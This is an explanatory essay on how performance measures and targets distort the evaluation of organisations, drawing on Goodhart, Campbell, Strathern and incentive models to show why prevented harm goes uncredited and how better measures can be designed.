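# How performance measures distort the evaluation of organisations, and why averted harms go uncounted

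## What an evaluation measures and what it leaves out

Performance measurement means judging people, programmes and technical systems by recorded figures, such as a hospital's waiting times or a police force's share of crimes solved. Governments and companies rely on it heavily, but it has two persistent weaknesses. People who are rewarded or penalised according to a figure tend to work towards that figure, and harm that somebody prevented is not recorded.

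### Two maintenance managers

Suppose a company owns two identical plants, with machines of the same make and age. Ward runs maintenance at one and Lind at the other. During the year, ten machines break down in Ward's plant. Ward's crew comes in at night, improvises spare parts and restarts each machine in four hours, while an ordinary crew would need ten hours. Nothing breaks down in Lind's plant, where the crew has spent the year inspecting bearings, changing oil and replacing parts that still worked.

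Head office then reviews both managers on a form that records repairs completed, average time to restart a machine, and money spent on parts. Ward gets the bonus for completing ten repairs with an excellent average restart time. Lind has no repairs or restart time to report, and spent a lot on parts for machines that were running well.

The company wants both managers to keep its machines running. That is its goal, meaning what the organisation wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A measure is a recorded figure that stands in for the goal, such as average restart time. A target is a value of a measure to which the company attaches reward, blame or funding, e.g. six hours, if managers earn a bonus for keeping their average below that. If a company recorded restart times only to plan its shifts, it would have a measure without a target.

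A measure can quickly become a target. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) gives an example from the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and unbelievably large, so the US military introduced the "body count", which was meant to be more cautious because it covered only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to rate battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a military aim, sometimes in place of holding territory.

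To compare Ward and Lind fairly, head office would need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action it is judging. Averted harm is the harm expected in the counterfactual minus the harm that occurred. If harm is measured in hours of lost production, and a plant like this under ordinary management has ten breakdowns a year, each stopping production for ten hours, the expected harm is 100 hours a year.

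- Ward: 100 − (10 × 4) = 60 hours averted
- Lind: 100 − 0 = 100 hours averted

Both did well and Lind did better, although a full comparison would also weigh the cost of Lind's parts against the cost of Ward's overtime. Lind's 100 hours don't appear on the form, but anyone can work out Ward's 60 from it by subtracting Ward's four hours per repair from the usual ten and multiplying by the number of repairs.

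The calculation is easy only because the case supplies the 100 hours. Real evaluators seldom have a twin plant for comparison. Campbell began his paper by saying that often nobody can tell whether a project had any effect, because so many other changes "would have been going anyway".

The evaluator also has to choose a counterfactual and state it, because a figure for averted harm means little without one. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a technical paper on defining harm, compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. In one example, Alice does not give Bob a set of clubs. If the default is that Bob gets nothing from Alice, she has not harmed him, but in other reasonable scenarios the same inaction counts as harm. Lind's 100 hours also depend on the default. Lind's averted harm would be far larger if the default were a plant with no maintenance at all, but so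 would that of almost anyone doing the same job. It might be close to zero if the default were the same plant under another careful manager.

Even a well-chosen default can give a strange result when two causes overlap. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. He would have died either way, so a plain comparison with and without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. The paper holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and repeats the comparison, and the heart attack then counts as the cause of death.

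Safeguards are the people, rules or systems whose job is to prevent harm. When they overlap, they need to be judged together as well as singly. Suppose Lind replaces a worn bearing in a machine that an automatic cut-out would have saved anyway. Removing either safeguard alone would leave the machine intact, so judged one at a time, neither averted any harm. A budget committee that reasoned this way could abolish both.

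### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about targets came from British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England in 1968, told the story in his memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). He and his colleagues had found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the quantity of money.

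The equation for broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, failed in 1972 and 1973, when broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart attributed much of this to the change of policy itself, which freed banks to compete for deposits. They bid interest rates up until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, stayed stable. Goodhart found that such equations performed badly in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred measure.

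At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned the observation into a joke, saying that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when officials try to use it to control something. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also made a point there that popular versions leave out, which is that officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the figure.

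The Thatcher government nevertheless made broad money the centrepiece of its strategy against inflation. In June 1980 it rose by nearly 5%, more than double the Bank's forecast, and it kept growing fast. But inflation came down at about the rate the government had wanted. An evaluator who looked only at the money target would have recorded a failure.

Campbell, by contrast, wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was meant to track. He called these "laws", in the plural, and the statement does make two claims, one about the indicator and one about the processes it monitors.

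Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, show how pressure to raise a measure can distort both the figure and the work it measures. Some American police departments under such pressure failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. Campbell also reported research by Jerome Skolnick on plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. This practice harms justice itself, because the burglar serves less time and the police close cases that they have not solved.

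Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the growth of audit in British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, the sentence appears in a passage on examinations. Her point was that the more everyone expects good examination results, the less the results distinguish one student from another. She was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad one. British universities still supply examples. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who fit their research topics to what they think journals expect, and both academics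 and managers who respond strategically to student satisfaction systems.

People now use the three statements almost interchangeably, which hides a practical difference. Goodhart described a regularity that breaks down. This requires no dishonesty, since the banks were simply competing for business, and an evaluator can detect it by comparing the measure with the goal again after the target is introduced. Campbell described corruption of the process being measured, which an evaluator has to find by looking at the work itself. The blog post *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* makes much the same distinction and quotes the view that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Strathern's sentence is a general maxim. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart's law" in this wide sense and identifies several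 distinct kinds of failure that the name covers.

The maxim is also too strong. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. Campbell, who admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, thought the American census and cost-of-living index were relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to study how the institutions that produced them achieved this. Some measures remain useful when they become targets, but evidence is needed to establish which ones do and under what conditions.

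### How prevention loses effort

Some of the damage comes from gaming, which is raising a measure in ways that do not serve the goal. The University of Bonn (2023) recounts that the colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Soon rats without tails were running about the city, and a few people had set up rat farms.

Honest staff, who falsify nothing, also shift their limited hours toward what their managers count. Campbell cited Peter Blau's study of a government employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did the job-seekers little good. When managers rated them by the number of people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

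An hour of inspection adds nothing to Lind's count of repairs and may even lower it, because every breakdown that Lind's crew prevents is a repair that the crew will never complete. Ward has no reason to start inspecting. If both managers read the form correctly and respond to it sensibly, the company will get fewer inspections and more breakdowns next year, although neither manager has cheated or neglected a written duty. The two weaknesses together reduce the effort put into prevention, because people shift their effort towards rewarded figures and prevented harm produces no figure. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* quotes an interviewee as saying, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened".

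Head office could have picked a better measure, and companies that can count the harm itself should usually do so. If the form had a line for hours of lost production, Lind would report zero against Ward's 40 and would rank higher. But this works because breakdowns are frequent and follow fairly soon after neglect. A badly run plant might suffer a boiler explosion only once in fifty years. If the form counted explosions, both managers would report zero nearly every year, and so would a manager who saved money by cancelling the boiler inspections.

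### Why organisations measure at all

Given all this, a company might be tempted to throw the form away. There are good reasons for keeping some version of it.

One reason to use measures is scale. A head office can send someone to inspect two plants, but for 200 it needs something quicker. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, an essay on metrics in management, argues that measures let people write rules, and that such rules are often pretty effective. Another reason is fairness. Campbell discussed programmes that admit applicants strictly by a score for need or merit, and argued that the gain in equity outweighs the small cost. He noted that administrators resist such scores because they like to be free to make exceptions, even to rules they designed themselves. Those exceptions may disadvantage applicants who have no friends in the office.

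Published figures also give something to check to outsiders, such as taxpayers, parents and shareholders, who pay for the work or depend on it but cannot watch it being done. Strathern accepted that accountability matters but argued that audit has "a life of its own" and endangers what it audits. *Audit Culture Revisited* (Shore and Wright, 2015) similarly argues that the spread of accounting techniques into measuring and ranking performance undermines professional autonomy. Hoskin went further and regarded bad measures as the inevitable result of accountability.

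One of Campbell's own examples suggests that outside scrutiny can also protect a measure. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to each pupil's gains on a test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the children the answers to particular test items.

Lind would not gain much if head office dropped the figures. It would rely on reputation instead, and everyone remembers who came in at three in the morning to restart the line. Prevention is hard to see with or without a form, so it is more useful to improve what the form records and how people read it.

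### The decisions an evaluator faces

Anyone judging a vaccination programme, a software testing team, or managers like Ward and Lind will face most of the following decisions, roughly in this order.

1. Which measure to adopt, and how strongly to reward it. This turns on distortion, the gap between the effort a measure rewards and the effort that serves the goal, which a simple model can express in numbers.
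2. How much to leave to the judgement of people who know the work.
3. Whether a target, once in force, has improved the work or only the figure.
4. How to credit work that pays off late, perhaps after the manager who did it has moved on.
5. What to conclude from a record with no accidents in it, since luck can produce one too.
6. How much harm a safeguard averted, and against which counterfactual.
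7. How to test a safeguard when the harm is too rare to count.
8. How to score a warning that people acted on, so that the predicted harm never came.
9. What to spend on AI systems.
10. What to spend on AI oversight, i.e. the testing, monitoring, human review and auditing of those systems, where much of the return is averted harm.
11. How far to trust the answers, given the evidence behind each method.

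## Choosing a measure and deciding how much to reward it

Economists study the choice of a measure with a model in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and earns a bonus based on one recorded figure. The model can be solved by hand, and its solution quantifies distortion. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the basic version to Feltham and Xie (1994). Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through a case with two tasks.

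### The bonus model

Suppose a plant manager puts effort a₁ into output and a₂ into prevention. Both are measured relative to what the manager would do for a flat salary, so zero means ordinary diligence and a negative number means less. The model has four parts.

- Value to the company is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth.
- The measure is g·a + noise = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise, where g₁ and g₂ are how far one more unit of effort on each task moves the figure.
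- Effort costs the manager |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each further unit is more tiring than the last.
- Pay is s + b × measure, where s is a salary and b is the bonus rate.

Gibbons assumes that a company can't pay for value directly, because value includes everything the company cares about and no court could enforce a contract based on it. If the company could, it wouldn't need to choose a measure to reward instead.

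The company sets the bonus rate first, and the manager then decides how much effort to put into each task. To choose a good rate, the company has to work out how the manager will respond to it. One more unit of effort on output adds bg₁ to the bonus and costs the manager a₁, so the manager keeps adding effort until a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, or a = bg for short. The manager's effort therefore depends on the measure and the bonus rate, not on what the work is worth to the company.

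The company sets b with this in mind. The salary only moves money from one side to the other, so the best b is the one that maximises the surplus, meaning the value of the effort minus its cost. Putting a = bg into f·a − |a|²/2 gives:

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is largest at b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the company could direct the manager's effort itself, it would choose a = f, and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives:

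share of the ideal surplus = (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows from the same point. The share is 100% when the arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) uses the squared cosine as an index of how well a measure fits the goal. The length of g does not affect the index, because a company that doubles every score can halve the bonus rate.

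Now let f = (3, 4), so that prevention is worth more than output. The ideal surplus is 25/2 = 12.5. If the company measures only output, g = (1, 0) and the best bonus rate is 3. The manager then puts three extra units of effort into output and none into prevention. That effort is worth 9 and costs 4.5, which leaves a surplus of 4.5, or 36% of the ideal.

The result is worse if skipping prevention raises the measured figure. Crews have to stop a machine to inspect it, so each unit of prevention might reduce measured output by half a point, which makes g = (1, −0.5). Then f·g = 3 − 2 = 1, |g|² = 1.25 and the best bonus rate is only 0.8. The manager works a little harder on output but does less prevention than under a flat salary, and the surplus is 0.4, about 3% of the ideal.

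| What the figure counts | g | Best bonus rate | Extra effort on output, prevention | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks at their true weights | (3, 4) | 1 | 3, 4 | 100% |
| Both tasks equally | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 98% |
| Output, with prevention at half weight | (1, 0.5) | 4 | 4, 2 | 80% |
| Output only | (1, 0) | 3 | 3, 0 | 36% |
| Output, less time lost to prevention | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8, −0.4 | 3% |

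The weights do not need to be very accurate. Equal weights are wrong here but still achieve 98% of the maximum surplus, while leaving prevention out loses almost two thirds of it. Gibbons and Kaplan consider a company that can pay to replace its measure with one at a smaller angle. In the example above, adding prevention at half weight to a measure of output alone raises the surplus from 4.5 to 10, so the company should be willing to pay up to 5.5 for the better measure.

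Setting the bonus rate too high can do more harm than setting it too low. The surplus falls back to zero at twice the best rate and is negative beyond that. A company that overlooked the −0.5 and kept a bonus rate of 3 would have a surplus of about −2.6, which is worse than paying no bonus. A bonus that is too small gives up some surplus, but in this model it never does worse than a flat salary. Starting low is therefore safer for anyone unsure about g.

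The bonus in the model rises in a straight line with the measure, whereas many real bonuses are paid only when the measure passes a hurdle. Gibbons points out that a worker who has passed the hurdle has no reason to go on. Hurdles also give people a reason to move results from one period to another. Division managers at the food company Heinz did this when they received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year.

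### Noise and distortion

Noise made no difference above because the manager did not mind risk. Most people do dislike pay that depends on luck. If σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the strength of the dislike, the manager counts the risk in the bonus as a cost of rb²σ²/2. Subtracting this from the surplus changes the best bonus rate to:

b = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²)

The reward should therefore be weaker when the measure is noisier. Budde shows that the surplus is then the ideal surplus multiplied by two fractions, cos²θ for alignment and |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²) for precision.

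*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, by the economist George Baker (2002), describes every performance measure by its distortion and its risk, and treats many problems in designing bonuses as a trade-off between them. Baker had found in 1992 that employers should reward a measure less strongly when it is less closely aligned with their objective, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) recount in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*.

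A precise measure can easily be a bad one. Even if the company counts output without error, rewarding that count yields only 36% of the ideal surplus. A broad assessment that weighs output and prevention equally but is noisy, with rσ² = 2, yields 98% × 2/(2 + 2) = 49%. The best bonus rate is then half what it would be without the noise. The noisy assessment remains the better choice until rσ² reaches about 3.4.

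*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) describes firms that narrow an evaluation to reduce the employee's risk, for example by judging a chief executive on accounting figures instead of the share price. It notes that this often distorts incentives towards the short term.

Choosing the measure that correlates best with value does not solve the problem either, because the correlation may come from outside events rather than from what the manager does. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a division's earnings and the firm's share price. The two may move closely together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager whose bonus depends on current earnings has no reason to do anything whose benefits come later.

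### When tasks compete for the same hours

In the model so far, a bonus for output does not affect prevention unless prevention itself lowers measured output. But real managers have limited hours, so effort on one task can make effort on another harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) includes this effect, which can change the best bonus completely.

Adding a term ka₁a₂ to the cost of effort makes the two tasks interfere with each other, where k runs from 0 (no interference) towards 1 (an hour spent on one is an hour taken from the other). The company measures only output, and measures it without error. For each extra unit of effort on output, the manager cuts prevention by k units, so the extra effort is worth 3 − 4k to the company instead of 3. This is also the best bonus rate in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula.

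- At k = 0 the best rate is 3, as before.
- At k = 0.5 it is 1, and the company gets about 8% of the ideal surplus.
- At k = 0.75 it is zero, although output is valuable and the company can measure it perfectly.

The plain cos²θ formula would give 36% in all three cases. Budde warns that it holds only when tasks are independent and equally hard, and derives a more general index that compares the effort a measure produces with the ideal effort. Doing one task can also make another easier. If a crew learns from repairing machines where to look during inspections, k might be −0.5. The best rate would then rise to 5 and the share to 68%, even though the measure still leaves out prevention.

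Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied the extreme case in which a worker's attention is fully interchangeable between tasks. Any bonus on the measurable task then draws all attention to it. If the other task is essential, the best contract is a flat salary, even for a worker who does not mind risk. This result depends on the paper's assumption that workers enjoy their work up to a point, and so will do a fair amount of it without a bonus. Staff who worked only for the bonus would do nothing on a flat salary.

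The theory may explain why bonuses are less common than expected. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial building contracts but rare in home remodelling contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while a homeowner who paid for speed would get less careful and courteous work. They admit that the reason could plausibly be that homeowners keep changing the design, so any deadline would lapse.

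Their fast-food example is more persuasive because it compares such similar businesses. When they wrote, chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Unlike a franchisee, a salaried manager would not bear the loss from running down the restaurant, so a strong bonus for current sales is much riskier with a manager.

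Strong rewards suit narrow jobs that are easy to check. Gibbons cites a study by Edward Lazear of a firm that installed car windscreens, where output rose after the firm replaced salaries with payment per windscreen. When a job mixes tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting it into one post with strong rewards for the easily measured tasks and another with weak rewards for the rest. A plant could pay its production staff by output and its inspectors a salary. If a job can't be split, a company can restrict what staff do with their time instead of rewarding results. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are partly a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

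### Hiring managers who lean the other way

For jobs that cannot be split, such as dividing a single budget, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) proposes choosing a manager whose priorities differ from the firm's. In the paper's model, a manager divides a fixed resource between two uses and knows more than the firm about which will pay off. The firm wants to offer a strong bonus so that the manager acts on this knowledge. But it can safely attach a strong bonus only to the use it measures well, which draws resources away from the other use. The firm therefore does best to hire someone who cares more than it does about the poorly measured use.

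In the simplest case, where all the variances equal 1, the best size for this bias is the gap in measurement quality between output and prevention, divided by 3m + n. Measurement quality is the correlation between a measure and what it stands for, m is how strongly managers dislike departing from the split they prefer, and n is the same for the firm. If the correlation is 0.9 for output and 0.2 for prevention, and m = n = 1, the bias should be 0.7/4 = 0.175. A firm that wants half its budget to go to prevention should therefore hire a manager who would like to spend 67.5% on it. Once both bonuses are set at their best levels, this manager spends 50% on prevention on average, while one who shared the firm's preference would spend about 38%.

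Lind, who would inspect bearings without a bonus for it, is the sort of manager they describe. Surprisingly, the firm should then reward Lind more strongly for output, and less for prevention, than a manager with no such preference. A strong output bonus on its own can therefore be a poor guide to how much a firm values prevention.

The gain from hiring the biased manager is modest in this example. If the surplus under a flat salary is 1, the best bonuses add about 0.17 with a manager who shares the firm's preference, and hiring the biased manager adds another 0.01. Chaigneau and colleagues give the general formula for this gain, which grows with the square of the gap in measurement quality when the variances are equal. The gain disappears when both uses are equally well measured, when neither measure is informative, or when the manager knows nothing that the firm does not.

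Both papers are theoretical, and the firm in the model knows what each candidate prefers, whereas real applicants can pretend to have the preferences an employer wants. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that hospitals hire doctors who like to take time over individual cases and then pay them on short-term outcomes, but they worry that such pay would attract doctors with the opposite preference. The result probably gives a company reason to look for people like Lind, but not to raise the output bonus before it has found them.

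### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

The bonus model holds f and g fixed however hard anyone tries to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways things can go wrong when a company selects on a measure or tries to raise it, and these often occur together.

The regressional route needs no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose a company scores 100 plant managers and promotes the one with the highest score. Each score is skill plus luck, the average is 50, and skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 10. The top score is 85, which is typical for the best of 100. The best estimate of that manager's skill is:

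50 + (85 − 50) × 100/(100 + 100) = 67.5

The fraction of the lead due to skill is the variance of skill divided by the variance of skill plus luck. The winner is probably good, but half of the lead was luck, and next year's score will probably be nearer 68. Head office might well attribute the lower score to the manager becoming lazy after being promoted.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this effect, because every inexact measure has some error to select for. But an evaluator can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, illustrates the effect with a basketball team picked on height alone, and calls it the easiest of the four to correct for because one can apply Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above.

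The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the manager of a small plant, where luck has a standard deviation of 20, scores 90. The estimate of that manager's skill is 50 + 40 × 100/500 = 58. The manager of a large plant, where luck has a standard deviation of only 5, scores 80, and the estimate is 50 + 30 × 100/125 = 74. The company should promote the second manager. If skill is steady, the company can estimate the fraction of the variance in scores that is due to skill by correlating the same managers' scores in two successive years.

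These calculations assume that luck follows a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure further depends heavily on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The law is more likely to hold when the gap has a long tail, meaning that errors are occasionally enormous. For example, in a database with a few misplaced decimal points, the highest of 10,000 scores is quite likely to be a typing error.

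On the extremal route, selection leads to cases unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Suppose a hospital group finds that wards with 85% of their beds full treat patients more cheaply than wards with 70% full. It then holds up the wards closest to 100% as models, though they have no bed free for an emergency. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A simple rule may fit the ordinary range well enough but fail outside it, or the relationship itself may change past some point. Their example of the second is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.

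The causal route begins when someone acts on a correlation without knowing what produces it. A company might notice that plants with complete inspection logs have few breakdowns, and order every plant to complete its logs. But careful managers were the reason for both the complete logs and the reliable machines, so the order adds paperwork without reducing breakdowns. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two related tests may both rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall, so the school can infer less about one score from the other.

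The adversarial route involves people with their own aims, who may exploit an existing measure or respond to a reward that the company has attached to it. The rat farms of Hanoi are one example. Gibbons describes another, in which car mechanics at the retailer Sears earned commission on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need. Sears abolished the commission in 1992. Keeping a measure secret or changing it from time to time can make it harder to exploit, but also less clear.

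The right response depends on how the measure fails. Statistical correction can account for luck, but it doesn't stop staff from gaming the measure, as they did at Sears. Even with honest staff, a measure can mislead if people mistake correlation for causation or use it outside the range where it was tested.

### Checks before adopting a measure

An evaluator can run most of these checks in a few days, before attaching any money to the figure.

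1. List every task in the job, including those that leave no record. Ask several people who do the work, separately, what an extra hour on each is worth and how far it would move the figure. Work out cos²θ from their answers. Rough numbers will do.
2. Look for minus signs. If people can raise the figure by neglecting something valuable, change the measure or leave it without a reward.
3. Find out where the extra hours would come from. If they would come out of unmeasured work, lower the bonus rate, split the job or pay a flat salary.
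4. Score some units whose quality is already known from close inspection. The form that ranked Ward above Lind would have failed this test.
5. Compare scores for the same people in two periods, estimate how much is luck, and shrink each score towards the average before ranking anyone.
6. Check that the target lies within the range of past records. If it lies outside, try it at one site first.
7. Before using a correlation to justify the measure, write down what causes what. Then change the supposed cause at a few sites and see whether the goal moves as well as the figure.
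8. Ask someone who knows the job to find the cheapest way of raising the figure without serving the goal. If it would take an afternoon, assume that somebody will do it.
9. Set the first bonus rate below the calculated best, because too high a rate can leave the company worse off than no bonus.

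## Designing measures that leave room for judgement

Even a measure that passes these checks will leave something out. A company can add measures to cover the gap, keep staff unsure which figures will count, or ask someone who knows the work to decide. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes the main options. A revised version, *Building less-flawed metrics*, compares them on cost, speed of feedback, simplicity, fairness and resistance to manipulation, and none does well on all five.

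### Adding measures and pairing them

A school scored only on reading and arithmetic gets no credit for teaching science, art or sport. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to cut it. The bonus model gave a similar result when the measure counted prevention at only half weight. But extra measures do little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more subjects, for example, does not stop pupils cheating, and it takes up more teaching time.

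Each added measure also competes for attention. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) argues that a new indicator soon becomes an objective in its own right, because managers arrange meetings around it, set targets for it and move resources when it changes. Sometimes a narrow reward works better. In an experiment by Liu and Bol, reported in the American Accounting Association's conference abstracts (2026), people used AI to develop creative proposals. Participants rewarded only for novelty produced proposals that scored higher on overall quality than those of participants rewarded for overall quality, and were no less clear or feasible. The AI was already helping with clarity and feasibility, so human effort contributed more when it went into novelty.

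Many organisations combine their measures into one score, which is easy to publish and compare. Suppose a hospital's safety figure rises from 80 to 90 while its figure for prompt treatment falls from 60 to 55. The average rises from 70 to 72.5, although patients wait longer. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (2024) sets out two conditions for a good set of scores. A hospital that improves on every measure should see its scores rise, and a hospital whose scores rise should have improved on the underlying measures. The average meets only the first condition. To meet both, the hospital has to report safety and promptness separately if they can move independently.

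A single total can also reverse a comparison. The hospitals below each treat 100 patients.

| | Complex cases who recover | Routine cases who recover | All patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 64 of 80 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 83% |
| South | 14 of 20 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 86% |

North gets better results with both kinds of patient but worse results overall, because it takes more of the difficult ones. Manheim cites a similar reversal in rankings of American state schools, where some diverse states with poor averages served every group of pupils better. Anyone who publishes a total should therefore also publish the results for each group.

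A second measure is most useful when it gets worse as people exploit the first. Managers can find one by asking how a lazy or desperate employee would improve the first figure, and what damage that would cause. Ward's crew could cut its restart time with hasty repairs, so the company should also count machines that fail again within 30 days. Aggressive selling raises this month's sales, but Manheim notes that it would later reduce repeat purchases. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) warns that doctors who depend on patient ratings may spend more time on bedside manner and less on difficult clinical decisions, and recommends adding longer-term outcomes such as recovery rates.

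The second figure is often available only months after the first, and someone has to decide what to do when they conflict. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies in the medical devices industry, in which managers struggled to reconcile demands on cost, quality and service. How a company framed the figures, through its stated values and routines, could strongly influence the managers' choices. Using a pair of measures therefore still requires judgement, and the company should say in advance which goal comes first.

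One way to settle the conflict is to turn the second measure into a limit, for example by paying the restart bonus only if fewer than 5% of repairs fail within 30 days. This removes the pressure to maximise, but staff may then treat the limit as a target. In Manheim's example, regulators capped airline crews' duty hours for safety. Airlines then scheduled crews as close to the cap as they could, and some crews may have worked longer than before.

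### Keeping staff unsure what will count

People cannot aim at a measure they do not know about. In exams, for example, pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. For this to work in a company, staff must understand the goal well enough to pursue it without seeing the measure. Staff also gradually work out the measure by comparing notes on who received a bonus, and managers may leak it if their own reviews depend on the results. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when an organisation uses each one once and then replaces it, as examiners do. But a company that keeps replacing its measures can no longer tell whether this year was better than last.

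A milder option is to publish all the measures but not their weights. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) recount in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that American law schools exploited the published weights in the rankings by the magazine U.S. News. Some cut their full-time intake to raise median entry scores, and others created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. Bevan and Hood argued in 2004 that English hospitals would game their targets less if their assessment were more random.

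Ederer and colleagues test this idea in a model with two tasks, where each manager finds one task easier and head office cannot tell which. Suppose the tasks are output and prevention. For a manager who finds output easier, each unit of prevention takes 1.2 times the effort of a unit of output, so the manager's cost is (a₁ + 1.2a₂)²/2, where a₁ is output and a₂ is prevention. For other managers, prevention is the easier task.

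If head office announces a bonus of 5 per unit on each task, a manager who prefers working on output puts 5 units of effort into output and none into prevention. A manager with the opposite preference does the reverse. Ederer and colleagues prove that offering managers a choice of contracts with known rates cannot get both kinds to work on both tasks, at least when pay rises in a straight line with each measure.

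Now suppose head office says that it will toss a coin after the year ends and pay 10 per unit on one task and nothing on the other. The average rate is still 5. But a manager who has worked only on output will get either a large bonus or none, and someone who dislikes risk will do some prevention as insurance. Using r for the strength of that dislike, as before, the manager's best choice satisfies two equations:

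a₁ + 1.2a₂ = 10/2.2 ≈ 4.5

a₁ − a₂ = ln(1.2)/(10r)

For r = 0.1, this gives about 2.2 units of output and 2.0 of prevention. A manager who minded risk only a tenth as much would choose 3.1 and 1.2, and one who was indifferent to risk would return to 5 units of output and no prevention. Total effort is lower with the coin toss, so the scheme is worthwhile only if the company needs both tasks done.

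The coin toss also makes the manager's pay depend more on luck. If errors in the two measures are independent, paying 10 on one of them doubles the variance those errors add to pay, compared with paying 5 on each. If the errors always move together, the variance is the same either way.

Ederer and colleagues find that some contract with known terms always beats the random one when managers have no hidden preference, when they hardly mind risk, or when balance between the tasks matters little to the company. The random contract does better, for example, when hidden preferences are slight, or when managers are very averse to risk and the measures are precise. They compare only simple contracts, and admit that a complicated contract with known terms could in theory do as well for less money, though few employees would understand it.

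These conditions are hard to check in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that staff may regard a bonus decided by coin toss as an insult. Randomness is probably easier to defend in choosing what to inspect.

A random audit checks a sample of records against the work itself. Suppose a fitter saves effort worth £100 by logging an inspection that never took place, and an auditor opens up 5% of the machines in the log. The fitter loses by lying, on average, if the penalty is more than £100/0.05 = £2,000. Someone who makes 40 false entries a year has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% chance of being caught at least once. The sample has to be random, because an auditor who always visits on Mondays checks only Monday's work. This kind of audit tests whether the log is true, but would not reveal that the company was inspecting the wrong machines.

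The last option is to choose the criteria after the event. This makes gaming harder because nobody knows in advance which figure to aim at, and it lets an evaluator ignore a figure that someone has plainly manipulated. Ederer and colleagues mention a related legal argument that vague standards in tax law and contracts are harder to exploit than specific rules. But the evaluator may choose criteria to suit a favourite or to justify a decision already made. To prevent this, Manheim suggests publishing the list of measures at the start and letting an uninvolved third party drop items or change their weights at the end, but not add any. Staff would still learn which measures counted too late to respond.

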